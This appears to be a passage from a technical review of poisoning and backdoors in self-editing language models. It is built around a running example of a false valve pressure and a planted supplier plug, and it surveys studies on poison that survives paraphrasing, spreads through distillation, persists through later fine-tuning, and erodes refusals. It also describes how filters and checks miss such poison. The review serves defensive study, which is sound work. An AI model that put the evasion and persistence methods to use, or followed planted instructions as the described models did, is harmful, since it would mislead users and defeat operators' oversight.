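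The proof of the second theorem shows only that β is at least as large as μ. If the two are equal, the harmless examples add nothing and the claimed strict improvement fails. They are likely to be equal when the document contains a false fact. A rewriter in the benign state would restate the Corvane valve's pressure as 9 bar just as readily as one in the malicious state, because nothing about the sentence looks harmful. The three retrieved texts might well be about valves, but they would fit the false figure as well as the true one.

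Neither theorem guarantees that a system can withstand a given number of poisoned examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) provides such a guarantee by changing the training instead of the text. It builds on a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on the next token. Each altered example can change at most one vote, so if the winning token leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, altering k examples cannot change the result. With 35 votes against 10, for instance, altering any 12 examples cannot change the result.

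This would be hard to combine with self-editing. An operator would have to keep all the training text from one document in a single part, so that a hostile document could change only one vote. But a legitimate manual would also change only one vote, and the group would never learn the valve's pressure from it. Any system that guarantees no single document can change its answer also cannot learn that answer from a single document.

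### Why a trigger is fragile and a claim is not

A backdoor works only if its trigger remains in the training examples. A word such as "BadMagic" adds nothing to the meaning of a request, so a paraphrase can leave it out and still be faithful. If paraphrasing kept the trigger one time in ten, only 40 of the 400 poisoned examples would still pair it with a harmful answer.

Rewriting may remove the trigger from a poisoned example but keep the harmful answer, leaving an example that is still poisoned but has no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt's results suggest that this matters, since 100 openly harmful examples among 5,000 raised compliance from 13% to 69%. A rewriter that removes triggers and little else could therefore turn a hidden backdoor into general misbehaviour, though that would be easier to notice because it would affect every user.

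A false claim survives faithful paraphrasing because it doesn't depend on particular wording. For example, a paraphrase of "the safe pressure is 9 bar" must keep the 9 to preserve the meaning. The attacker also doesn't need a special phrase later on, since an engineer will get the false figure however they word their question about the valve.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct evidence for this difference in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied whether hostile comments on public web pages could reach the training data of new models, and what happens when a model rewrites the text along the way. Rewriting removed the effect of repeated instructions and of unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. In the main experiments,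 such claims favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus.

Losing a third of the claims is a modest obstacle, because an attacker who plants comments could make up for it by planting 50% more. A self-editing system may also restate the same passage several times, as SEAL does by writing five self-edits per passage. If each restatement independently had a two-thirds chance of keeping a claim, at least one of the five would keep it 99.6% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a generator that omits a claim once is likely to omit it again for the same reason.

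A filter for planted instructions would not catch the claims that survive rewriting. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes the same limit in the stored memory of AI assistants, where a system that already had the true answer to check a stored claim against would not need the memory.

A trigger that is a topic should survive rewriting as well as a claim does. Halloran and Bhatt tested something close to this, an attack that opened requests with "Discussing OpenAI", but their averages over five attacks don't show whether rewriting worked less well against this one.

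### Traits that survive a faithful paraphrase

The way a model writes can also carry a payload that doesn't appear as a phrase or a claim. Subliminal learning suggested this for lists of numbers, and later studies tested it on ordinary prose.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma-3-12B to answer the 52,000 requests in the Alpaca training set. The requests asked for short answers, and a system prompt instructed the model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the target or hinted at it, using about 100 search patterns and an AI judge that had been told how the attack worked. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them 50 versions of questions such as which country was their favourite. Models trained on similar data from a neutral generator almost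 never named the target.

One defence used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer before training. The table compares its results with those of a control that deleted a random tenth of the data.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, control | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
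| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

On average, paraphrasing lowered the rate at which GPT-4.1 named the target from 57% to 39%, and the rate for the smaller model from 60% to 32.5%. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them. Their broader conclusion still holds, because most of the trained models favoured the target far more often than models trained on clean data.

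Paraphrasing can change an answer's wording while keeping the generator's choice of content, which may explain how the trait survived. When asked for three party tasks that people often forget, the pro-British generator listed ice, bin liners and extension cords. GPT-5.1-mini replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags" but kept the same three items. Requests with many possible answers also passed on the trait much better than requests with few, which fits this explanation, though the researchers have not identified the features responsible.

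They also built a backdoor triggered by a topic. Gemma paraphrased the requests under a pro-Reagan prompt and answered them under a pro-Catholic one. The trained models then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, even after GPT-5.1-mini had paraphrased Gemma's answers. In other experiments, the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, unlike with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Honest data might therefore dilute such a trait, but a self-edit written entirely under the influence of one hostile document would not be diluted unless the operator mixed in text from other sources.

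In that study, a neutral model did the paraphrasing. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested the reverse, giving the trait to the paraphraser instead of the text. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the rest. When the paraphraser loved dolphins, the newly trained copy chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

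The researchers then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The paraphrases kept the insults, and the copy trained on them still chose dolphins 18 points more often. A second judge and some manual checks found that few paraphrases had softened the insult. The copy must have picked up the preference from the choice of words, because the meaning of the text was hostile to dolphins. Blank and colleagues repeated the basic effect with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B and found that one steering vector accounted for it here too.

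This setup is closer to self-editing than Halloran and Bhatt's, because the paraphraser and the learner start with the same weights. But the trait came from a system prompt about the model's own feelings, so it remains doubtful whether a document on valves could induce a trait.

An operator might try banning the words that reveal a trait. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this on models that had a preference for an animal or an emotion and wrote only lists of numbers or symbols. The researchers found the character that each model overused, banned it, and checked whether the model began to overuse another. It did in 102 of 192 cases, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a model that preferred snails wrote "snail". When they banned "snail" and then "sna", it wrote fragments that began with "sn".

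A ban can still reduce what the learner picks up. Kim and Choi's widest ban left most of the difference between two models' outputs intact but cut the measured transfer of the preference to a quarter. Disabling the small circuit that writes the trait into the text halved the transfer without banning anything. These results come from number lists, so they are only a rough guide to prose. If the water company banned the name Ostrel Services from its self-edits, a generator that had followed the planted instruction might refer to the firm another way.

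### Moving the defence into a self-editing system

Halloran and Bhatt prompt their rewriter to remove anything malicious. SEAL's generator is instead prompted to write implications of the passage, and its reward favours answers that agree with the passage. An operator could add the safety prompt to SEAL's instructions, but that prompt is written as if an attacker had tampered with every text, which was true of half the examples in the backdoor tests. A rewriter given this prompt might delete or tone down a blunt safety warning in an honest manual.

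The place where the extra rewriting happens also matters. If a separate model rewrites the manual before the generator reads it, that model might drop the instruction to recommend Ostrel Services, or it might obey it, as the models that Alimaskina and colleagues tested usually did. Halloran and Bhatt's results don't cover this risk, because their poisoned examples were aimed at the learner and contained no commands for the rewriter.

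If the separate model rewrites the self-edit instead, it is less likely to encounter a command, because the generator may already have turned the instruction into a plain recommendation. The rewriter would probably preserve that recommendation, so the payload would remain after both models had processed the text.

Unlike self-editing, a separate model would still replace some of the generator's habits of wording with its own, which should weaken any trait that passes between copies with the same weights. The GPT-5.1-mini results suggest this would help only in part. The operator would also have to leave the original document out of the training set, as Halloran and Bhatt did. SEAL's released code keeps the passage in the training set, so any trigger in the passage would reach the learner however well the rewriter worked.

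Of the methods Halloran and Bhatt tested, open-book rewriting is the most promising to adapt, but it would need a different collection of texts. Their harmless texts show the rewriter how acceptable writing looks, which helps against openly harmful content. To catch a false pressure, the rewriter would need texts that state the true one. If the water company's collection included the manufacturer's data sheet, the rewriter would have both 6 bar and 9 bar in its input. It could keep the right figure, keep the wrong one or report the conflict, and no published experiment shows how often it would do each.

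## When the model writing the data is already poisoned

The generators and rewriters discussed so far started with clean weights, and hostile material reached them only through a document or a prompt. After one bad update, a self-editing system no longer has clean weights. If the water company's assistant has learned that the Corvane valve is safe at 9 bar, the same weights write its next self-edit, so the claim could appear there even if the next document is harmless. Nobody has tested this in a self-editing model, but researchers have tested a similar case, in which a poisoned model writes the training data for another model.

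### Why ordinary poisoning rarely spreads

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned a model and measured how often the poison appeared in text it wrote. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. In some runs the payload was a claim or an opinion, such as that the constant e is 3.14 (it is about 2.72) or that OpenAI is the best technology company. In others it was a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then asked the poisoned model ordinary questions from the same collections and treated its answers as training data for a second model. The share of answers that contain the payload is the payload rate, which they call the infection rate.

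The poisoned models usually learned the attack. In runs that used Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection, the models did what the attacker wanted in 86% to 99% of tests, but at most 0.02% of the data they wrote contained the payload. Liang and colleagues report a payload rate below 0.1% for ordinary attacks, but their detailed results range from 0% to 1.1%, so "about 1% at most" is a safer summary.

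They attribute the low rates to the questions the model was asked. Among 4.3 million questions from three public collections, between 0.00% and 0.24% of each sample concerned a poisoned subject. A model that has learned a false value for e would not normally state it when asked for a travel plan. Poisoning even 40% of the first model's training data would not make questions on poisoned subjects more common, because the second model's developer chooses the questions.

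As a rough formula,

payload rate ≈ s × q,

where s is the share of prompts on the poisoned subject and q is the chance that the model states the payload when the subject comes up. The formula leaves out payloads that appear off topic. The 1.1% came from the false value of e, in a collection of reasoning problems where the share of relevant questions rounded to zero.

### What changes when a document sets the subject

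In a self-editing system the prompt contains a document, so whoever supplies the document largely chooses the subject. The following figures are an illustration, apart from the 0.23%, which is one of the shares that Liang and colleagues measured. If 0.23% of prompts concern the poisoned subject and the model states the payload 90% of the time, the payload rate is

0.23% × 90% ≈ 0.2%.

If every prompt concerns the subject and the model states the payload only half the time, the payload rate is

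100% × 50% = 50%.

The second model reproduces the payload less reliably but writes about 240 times as much of it.

How far this applies to the water company depends on which document follows the bad update. If it is a payroll policy, s is close to 0 and the claim about the valve should stay out of the self-edit. If it is a page about the valve, s is close to 1. The attacker could supply that page without putting anything false in it. SEAL's prompt asks for indirect implications as well as direct ones, so a plain description of the valve's uses that doesn't give a pressure might lead the assistant to fill in 9 bar from its weights. An operator who checked the page for false claims and planted instructions would find none.

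Honest documents can have the same effect, because a water company's files mostly concern water equipment. If 5% of them dealt with the Corvane valve and the assistant stated the false figure half the time, 2.5% of the self-edits would contain it. But a document that gives the correct pressure should lower q considerably, because the generator then has the right figure in its context and is prompted to work from the passage. Training on that self-edit might correct the earlier error. The false claim is most likely to reappear in self-edits of documents that mention the valve without stating its pressure.

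A planted behaviour may have more chances to reappear than a single planted figure. Almost any equipment manual mentions repairs, so an assistant that had learned to recommend Ostrel Services could recommend it in self-edits about pumps or meters.

### Poison inside ordinary examples

In the attack that gives their paper its name, Liang and colleagues removed the dependence on the subject by placing the payload inside ordinary examples about other things, still in only 2% of the training data. The model learned to insert it into answers to unrelated questions. In the most effective version, 62% of the answers contained the false value of e and 88% recommended OpenAI. The rates for the backdoors ranged from 22% to 67%. Some versions had rates under 2%.

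The high rates are surprising, because a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would insert the payload in about 2% of answers. Liang and colleagues analyse where in a text a payload is most likely to take hold, but their analysis doesn't fully explain a thirtyfold or fortyfold rise.

The payload rate also overstates the damage, because it counts any answer that contains the payload's words. One answer in the paper gives e as 3.14 and adds that this is actually the value of pi. In another run the payload was an insult to Donald Trump, and some answers repeated it and then called for respecting different opinions. A second model trained on such answers would learn some of the correction along with the claim.

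The researchers trained further models on the generated data, in a chain of five generations. With ordinary poisoning, the attack success rate dropped sharply after the first generation. With the payload inside ordinary examples, it held steady and in places rose, though they show this only in a graph, without exact numbers. However, this method often made the first model carry out the planted behaviour less reliably. With one backdoor, the model refused triggered requests 58% of the time instead of 100%.

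An attacker who controls only a document can't place text inside other people's training examples, but the generator might add his text if it follows an instruction planted in the document. The models that Alimaskina and colleagues tested usually followed such instructions. If the assistant is trained on answers that all end with a plug for Ostrel Services, it might add one to text about other documents too. The habit might not spread as far as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because all the examples would come from one manual.

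Liang and colleagues tested a defence that filters out texts whose perplexity rises suddenly partway through, which can mark where foreign material begins. It caught 87% of poisoned examples when the payload was inserted at a random point, but only 29% when the researchers had made it fit its surroundings. It also flagged 14% of clean examples. In a training set with 2% poison, the filter would discard nearly eight clean examples for each poisoned one, even at the 87% detection rate. It would probably do worse on a self-edit, because the generator writes the payload in its own words, with no join to detect.

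### Poison that grows between teacher and student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, poisoned a teacher and measured what its student learned. The teacher was Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which they trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. They then trained the student, the 2-billion-parameter version, on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. The poisoned answers did what the prompt asked but also advertised an invented company, Gibble.

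In one attack, all 25 poisoned examples concerned one of the student's ten tasks, summarising product reviews. In the other, 50 poisoned examples covered the student's tasks in general. The table gives the share of answers that advertised Gibble.

| Attack | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 examples, one task | That task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 examples, one task | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
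| 50 examples, many tasks | The student's training tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 examples, many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

On the tasks that the attacker targeted, the student's lead over the teacher is no larger than the variation between runs. The lead is probably real, though, because the student was also ahead with every other payload and pair of models that Chaudhari and colleagues tried. The jump on new tasks is much larger, probably because of the payload rate. Advertisements appeared in 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but in about 70% of the student's, spread over ten tasks, so the student's training rewarded adding an advertisement almost everywhere.

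The small share of prompts on any one subject gave no protection here, because the attacker could sample prompts from the source the developer would use. In the one-task attack, 500 of the student's 5,000 prompts asked for review summaries, so s was 10%. The formula gives a payload rate of 10% × 69.4%, or about 7%, from poison that made up 0.25% of the teacher's data. An attacker who writes the document that a self-editing system will read has even more direct control over the prompts.

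The advertisement also transferred between model families. On new tasks, a poisoned Qwen2 teacher with 14 billion parameters advertised Gibble in 1.6% of answers, while its Gemma student did so in 46.8%. Hidden traits that pass through unrelated data rarely transfer between different models, but this advertisement appeared in the text itself, where any student could learn it. In another test, a student that began as a base model advertised in 50.6% of its answers on new tasks, compared with 36.6% for one that began as an assistant. SEAL's experiments on factual passages used a base model, which may be the more susceptible kind.

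Chaudhari and colleagues could not find the poisoned examples with existing filters. Poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, lower than the 14.1 of clean ones, and a language model that rated examples for bias gave both kinds similar scores. Poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on MMLU, so testing general ability would not expose the attack.

The researchers instead propose written rules for each task, such as a rule that a review summary must not suggest other products. A model would check each training example against the rules, and a person would review the ones it flagged. The water company could add a rule that self-edits must not recommend suppliers. This would catch the line about Ostrel Services, along with some legitimate advice. Like the filters for planted instructions, such rules would miss the false pressure.

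### When the teacher scores the student's own text

Distillation can also work without the teacher writing anything. In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, the teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given each possible token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student towards them. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested whether a backdoor can pass this way. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens that the student wrote, their training minimises

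(1/n) Σ KL( P(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁ ; θ) ‖ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁ ; φ) ),

where θ is the student, φ is the frozen teacher and the sum runs over every position k in the answer.

Researchers planted a backdoor in the teacher, so that an uncommon word in a prompt made it comply with harmful requests. They then trained clean students on about 10,000 prompts and supplied no harmful answers. When about 50 of the prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the students complied with 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered harmful requests, depending on the pair of models. When 2% contained it, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that learned from a poisoned copy of itself complied with 89.2%. The same student complied with only 56.7% when it trained on the teacher's written answers.

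Deleting the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them did not stop the transfer, because the teacher's probabilities carry the signal even along a harmless answer. Let δ(v) be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for token v with the trigger, divided by its probability without the trigger. The trigger then changes the training push on the student's score for v in proportion to

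p(v) × [ δ(v) − average δ ],

where p(v) is the student's current probability for v, and the average is weighted by those probabilities. A word that the trigger makes more likely therefore receives an upward push even if the student never writes it. When the researchers removed the difference between the teacher's triggered and untriggered probabilities, the student's behaviour became almost the same with and without the trigger.

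Their defence targets that difference. It replaces rare words in the prompt with synonyms, compares the teacher's predictions for the two versions, and uses the predictions for the reworded prompt wherever the two differ too much. Attack success fell from 89.2% to 15.0%, while four older defences left it between 30.8% and 55.0%. Stricter settings also weakened the student, which scored 59.8% on MMLU at the recommended setting and 64.3% at a looser one that let 40% of attacks through. Swapping synonyms, like paraphrasing, would help little against a trigger that is a topic.

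*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports a similar transfer in training meant to teach students to refuse harmful requests, again from only a few poisoned examples. The paper's defence slows the student's learning, which delays the transfer in several settings but does not remove the teacher's backdoor. Fu and colleagues' largest student had 8 billion parameters, and they tested only single prompts with short answers, so their results may not hold for larger models or long documents.

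### A model that is its own teacher

Fu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter pair resembles a self-editing model because the teacher and the student came from the same original weights. On-policy self-distillation is a closer match because the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context, such as a reference solution (*TeachBack*, 2026). If that information were a hostile document, the teacher's probabilities could shift in the attacker's favour even if its weights contained no backdoor.

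| Condition | Liang and colleagues | Chaudhari and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Self-editing model after a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner before training | Clean | Clean | Clean | Already poisoned |
| Generator (or teacher) and learner | Two separate models | Two models, sometimes from different families | Two models, one pair from the same original weights | One model |
| Who sets the subject | The developer | The developer, but the attacker can sample similar prompts | The developer, with a few triggered prompts mixed in | Whoever supplies the document |

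In the published studies the payload had to reach a clean model. In a self-editing system it is already in the learner, so the question is whether training on its own text makes it stronger. Suppose the model wrote with no document in context and sampled each word at its own probabilities. The text would then, on average, give no initial push in any direction, because

Σ P(y ; θ) ∇ log P(y ; θ) = ∇ Σ P(y ; θ) = ∇ 1 = 0,

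where the sums run over every possible text y and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the weights can alter their sum.

Any average push must therefore come from the document. After the bad update in the earlier example, the assistant gave the valve's pressure as 9 bar 71% of the time. If a new document raised that rate to 90% while the assistant wrote its self-edit, training would tend to strengthen the false claim. If the document stated 6 bar and lowered that rate to 5%, training would tend to weaken the claim.

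A system that trains on one self-edit at a time can end up far from this average. If a document left the probability of the false answer at 71%, the assistant would still most likely write 9 bar, and training on that line for ten epochs would push the probability well above 71%. A generator that always chose its most probable word would write 9 bar every time the pressure came up, and each of those self-edits would reinforce the claim.

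An operator could break this loop by having a frozen copy of the original model write every self-edit and training only the learner. With LoRA, that means switching the adapter off while the model writes. The frozen copy could still restate or obey hostile text in the current document, but it would carry nothing over from earlier documents. It would also lack the true facts the learner had gained from them, so it might write poor training data from a manual that assumes knowledge of an earlier one.

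## Many updates in a row: accumulation, persistence and checks before an update is kept

If a frozen copy of the model writes every self-edit, a bad update can't affect the training data for the next one. But the learner's weights still change with each document, and after hundreds of updates its behaviour may shift in ways that no single document caused. Researchers have mostly looked for such shifts in whether a model still refuses harmful requests, as its safety training taught it to.

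### Refusals can weaken without an attacker

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after training on machine-generated tasks. There was no attacker, and the tasks were unrelated to safety.

| Model | What it trained on | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base and coding versions, 7 and 14 billion parameters | Coding puzzles that the model set for itself and then solved | HarmBench (400 harmful requests) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000); for the coding versions, also 160 requests for malicious code |
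| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Planning tasks in generated environments | Agent-SafetyBench (2,000 cases in which an agent might do harm) |
| UI-TARS, 7 billion parameters | Computer tasks matched to its recent failures | 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a test for agents that operate a computer |

The Qwen and Llama models all became less safe. The UI-TARS agent got worse in most categories of risk, carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoiding phishing sites. When Shao and colleagues tested two of the smaller Qwen models every ten steps of a 200-step run, safety declined gradually. They also gave one self-trained Qwen model a short round of safety training, but this raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

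Some of those Qwen models were base models, which had little safety training to lose. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from three assistant models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each with two methods in which a model learns from problems it has generated, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. At the start the models refused 96% to 99% of the requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, and were about 70% to 75% after 500 steps.

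One SEAL self-edit of twelve lines takes 120 steps, so self-edits for five documents would take more steps than those runs. The comparison is loose because SEAL trains on statements, at a different learning rate and without a reward for solving problems. How fast a self-editing assistant would lose its refusals is unknown.

Training a model on a harmful request can weaken its refusals even when the training text contains no answer. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a few training steps on only the text of a harmful request made several smaller models more likely to comply with it, while the largest models barely changed.

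Liu and colleagues propose to prevent the decline during training. They look inside the original model for features, patterns of activation that they can interpret, and pick out those that contribute to refusals, which make up less than 2% of the total. Training then follows the rule

θ ← θ + η (g − λa),

where η is the learning rate, g is the direction that improves the task, a is the direction in which the refusal features drift fastest from their original values, and λ sets how strongly the method resists that drift. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a safety reward, at less computing cost and with little loss of ability. The method depends on a separately trained tool for reading a model's features, which exists for only some models. It would also do nothing about the Corvane valve, since a false pressure can enter the weights without disturbing any refusal.

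### Ordinary prompts can do more damage than harmful ones

An attacker who can add material to the stream might be expected to speed up the decline by adding harmful requests. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that this usually had the opposite effect. They studied a method that lets a model learn from questions without knowing the correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and a program takes the most common answer, ŷ, as the label. The reward for an answer y is

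r(y) = 1 if y = ŷ, and 0 otherwise.

The method assumes that the most common answer to a maths problem is often correct. For a harmful request, it rewards whatever the model already tends to do. If a model refuses a request three times in four, a vote over 64 answers will almost always favour refusal, and training makes refusal even more likely.

Khattar and colleagues trained five assistant models on competition maths problems, alone or mixed with other prompts. The table shows how often each model complied with requests from JailbreakV-28k, a collection of harmful requests worded to get around safety training.

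| Model | Before training | Maths only | Maths and harmful requests | Maths and 50 ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Across three collections of harmful requests, adding them to the training data lowered compliance in 13 of 15 cases. Compliance rose in only one, from 82% to 94% for the larger Qwen model. Khattar and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the program using the last token of each answer as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so their labels match and win the vote, while harmful answers end in many different ways.

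Training on the 50 ordinary prompts, which came from a public collection of everyday instructions, made all five models 2 to 16 percentage points more compliant with harmful requests. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. That explanation is incomplete, because answers to everyday instructions also end in many different ways, so the vote should have little to reward.

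Adding either kind of prompt left the models worse at maths than training on maths alone. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 22.0% to 31.5% with maths alone, but fell to 16.9% with the ordinary prompts and 18.1% with the harmful ones. The researchers had lengthened these runs from 250 to 350 steps so that the models would still see as much maths. In the logs of runs with harmful requests, they found models falling back on stock phrases, such as calling a problem a classic whose answer is 0.

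One filter gave no reward when the winning answer was not a number. In a test on the smallest model, it worked when the harmful requests arrived as separate prompts. It failed when a prompt joined a harmful request to a maths problem, because the answer still contained a number. Such combined prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance on JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45%. When the combined prompts used a different set of harmful requests, its compliance rose for 100 steps and then fell back, so the attack isn't reliable.

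These results don't transfer directly to a self-editing model, which trains on restatements without holding a vote. Self-study is a closer match because it trains on thousands of ordinary questions and answers. If everyday instructions weaken refusals there too, honest manuals alone could have that effect, with no hostile text for a filter to catch.

The evidence on how much safety decline to expect also conflicts. Liu and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 assistant lost roughly a quarter of its refusals after training on problems it had generated, but Khattar and colleagues found that training the same model on maths problems alone changed little. The studies used different training methods and different harmful requests, either of which could explain the gap. Safety decline therefore seems common in self-training but not inevitable.

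### Whether later updates remove a payload

A gradual loss of refusals needs no attacker, but a false pressure or a plug for Ostrel Services usually does. Whether such a payload lasts depends on the updates that follow. For a small update on a clean document, the change in the training loss on the payload is approximately

ΔL ≈ −η (g_p · g_c),

where g_p is the gradient of the loss on the payload and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean document. A higher loss means that the model has partly forgotten the payload. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the clean update weakens the payload. If they are unrelated, it leaves the payload almost untouched, and if they point the same way, it strengthens the payload.

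Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this with backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models learned to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, but to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then trained them on clean examples of the same task, and after that on programming and maths problems mixed with more clean examples of that task. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage for the two larger models.

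| Backdoor | Model | When planted | After clean training on the same task | After training on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare words | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger of rare words | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger optimised to survive | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger optimised to survive | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
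| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 49% | 53% | 55% |

In the smallest model, the plain trigger still worked 70% of the time after the first clean round. So clean updates can remove a simple backdoor, but unevenly, and a backdoor designed to last may survive all of them.

Cui and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model before releasing it, with full control over the trigger and the weights. An attacker who supplies one document can't edit the weights, and the generator would probably destroy a carefully chosen string when it rewrites the document. This second attacker's backdoor would be more like the plain ones, which mostly faded.

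A false fact may last longer than a plain backdoor, even without being optimised. The clean examples in the first round taught the models normal behaviour on the same task the backdoor had corrupted. The equivalent for the water company would be more documents stating that the Corvane valve is safe at 6 bar. Documents on payroll or pumps would weaken the false figure only through the gradual forgetting that affected true facts in SEAL's experiments.

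Methods that keep a model from forgetting can also preserve the payload. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the optimised backdoor fell to 67% when the last round of training left out the original task. It stayed at 100% when the researchers mixed in clean examples of that task, a common remedy for forgetting called replay. A self-editing system that replayed its old self-edits instead of clean examples would train again on the line with the 9 bar figure.

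### Comparing the self-edit with its source

SEAL keeps every update, but an operator could add checks before or after training. The check that takes the least compute is to have a second model compare each line of the self-edit with the document and delete any line the document doesn't support.

This comparison would catch a payload that comes from the generator's weights, such as the figure of 9 bar added to the self-edit of an honest page that gives no pressure. But if the hostile manual gives the figure of 9 bar, the line agrees with its source and passes. A recommendation of Ostrel Services might also pass, since the manual mentions the firm. The comparison also wouldn't catch a trait carried by word choice, like the preference for dolphins that got past a judge that checked meaning.

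No one appears to have published a test of this check as a defence for a self-editing model. The nearest evidence is for a different check, which scans what an agent writes for signs of an attack. Lin and colleagues ran 40 attacks against Hermes, an open-source agent framework that updates itself, and its built-in security scanner blocked one.

The comparison would take one model call per line, or fewer if the second model judged a whole self-edit at once. It would also reduce learning somewhat. SEAL prompts its model for indirect implications, which by definition go beyond what the document states, so a strict judge would delete many of the lines that make the method work. A lenient judge would keep "The Corvane valve can serve mains that run at 8 bar", which follows from the false figure.

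### Testing the updated copy

An operator can also train a copy of the model, test it, and discard it if it does badly. Antonelli and colleagues tested a version of this check on models that train briefly before answering a request and then return to their original weights. The operator keeps 100 harmful questions secret, each paired with the opening words of a harmful answer. Let PPL be the perplexity of those opening words, which falls as the model finds them more likely. For each question i, the check computes

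Dᵢ = PPL(before the update) − PPL(after the update),

and then divides the average of Dᵢ by its standard deviation. If the result exceeds a threshold set for that model, the update has probably made harmful answers more likely, and the operator rejects it.

On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the check caught every update trained on harmful examples and wrongly flagged at most 2% of those trained on ordinary instructions or maths. It requires only two extra passes over a small set of questions. The researchers expect that an attacker who learned or guessed those questions could evade it. Each tested update came from a handful of examples, so the results don't show whether the check would notice a slow decline.

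A test that compares each update only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers a model's refusal rate by a quarter of a percentage point. On a test of 520 harmful requests, the measured rate for a model that refuses 97% of them would vary by about 0.75 points through chance alone, so no single drop would stand out. After 100 updates, the rate would have fallen by 25 points. An operator should therefore also compare each version with the original model.

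*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a system that revises its own safety instructions. The system keeps a revision only if neither unsafe answers nor refusals of harmless requests increase, and otherwise restores the previous version exactly. The limit on refusals stops the system from appearing safe by refusing everything. With a small test, however, chance would make such a rule reject some harmless updates and accept some bad ones. Repeated selection on the same questions also favours updates that happen to do well on them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore proposes testing accepted updates separately from the scores used to select them.

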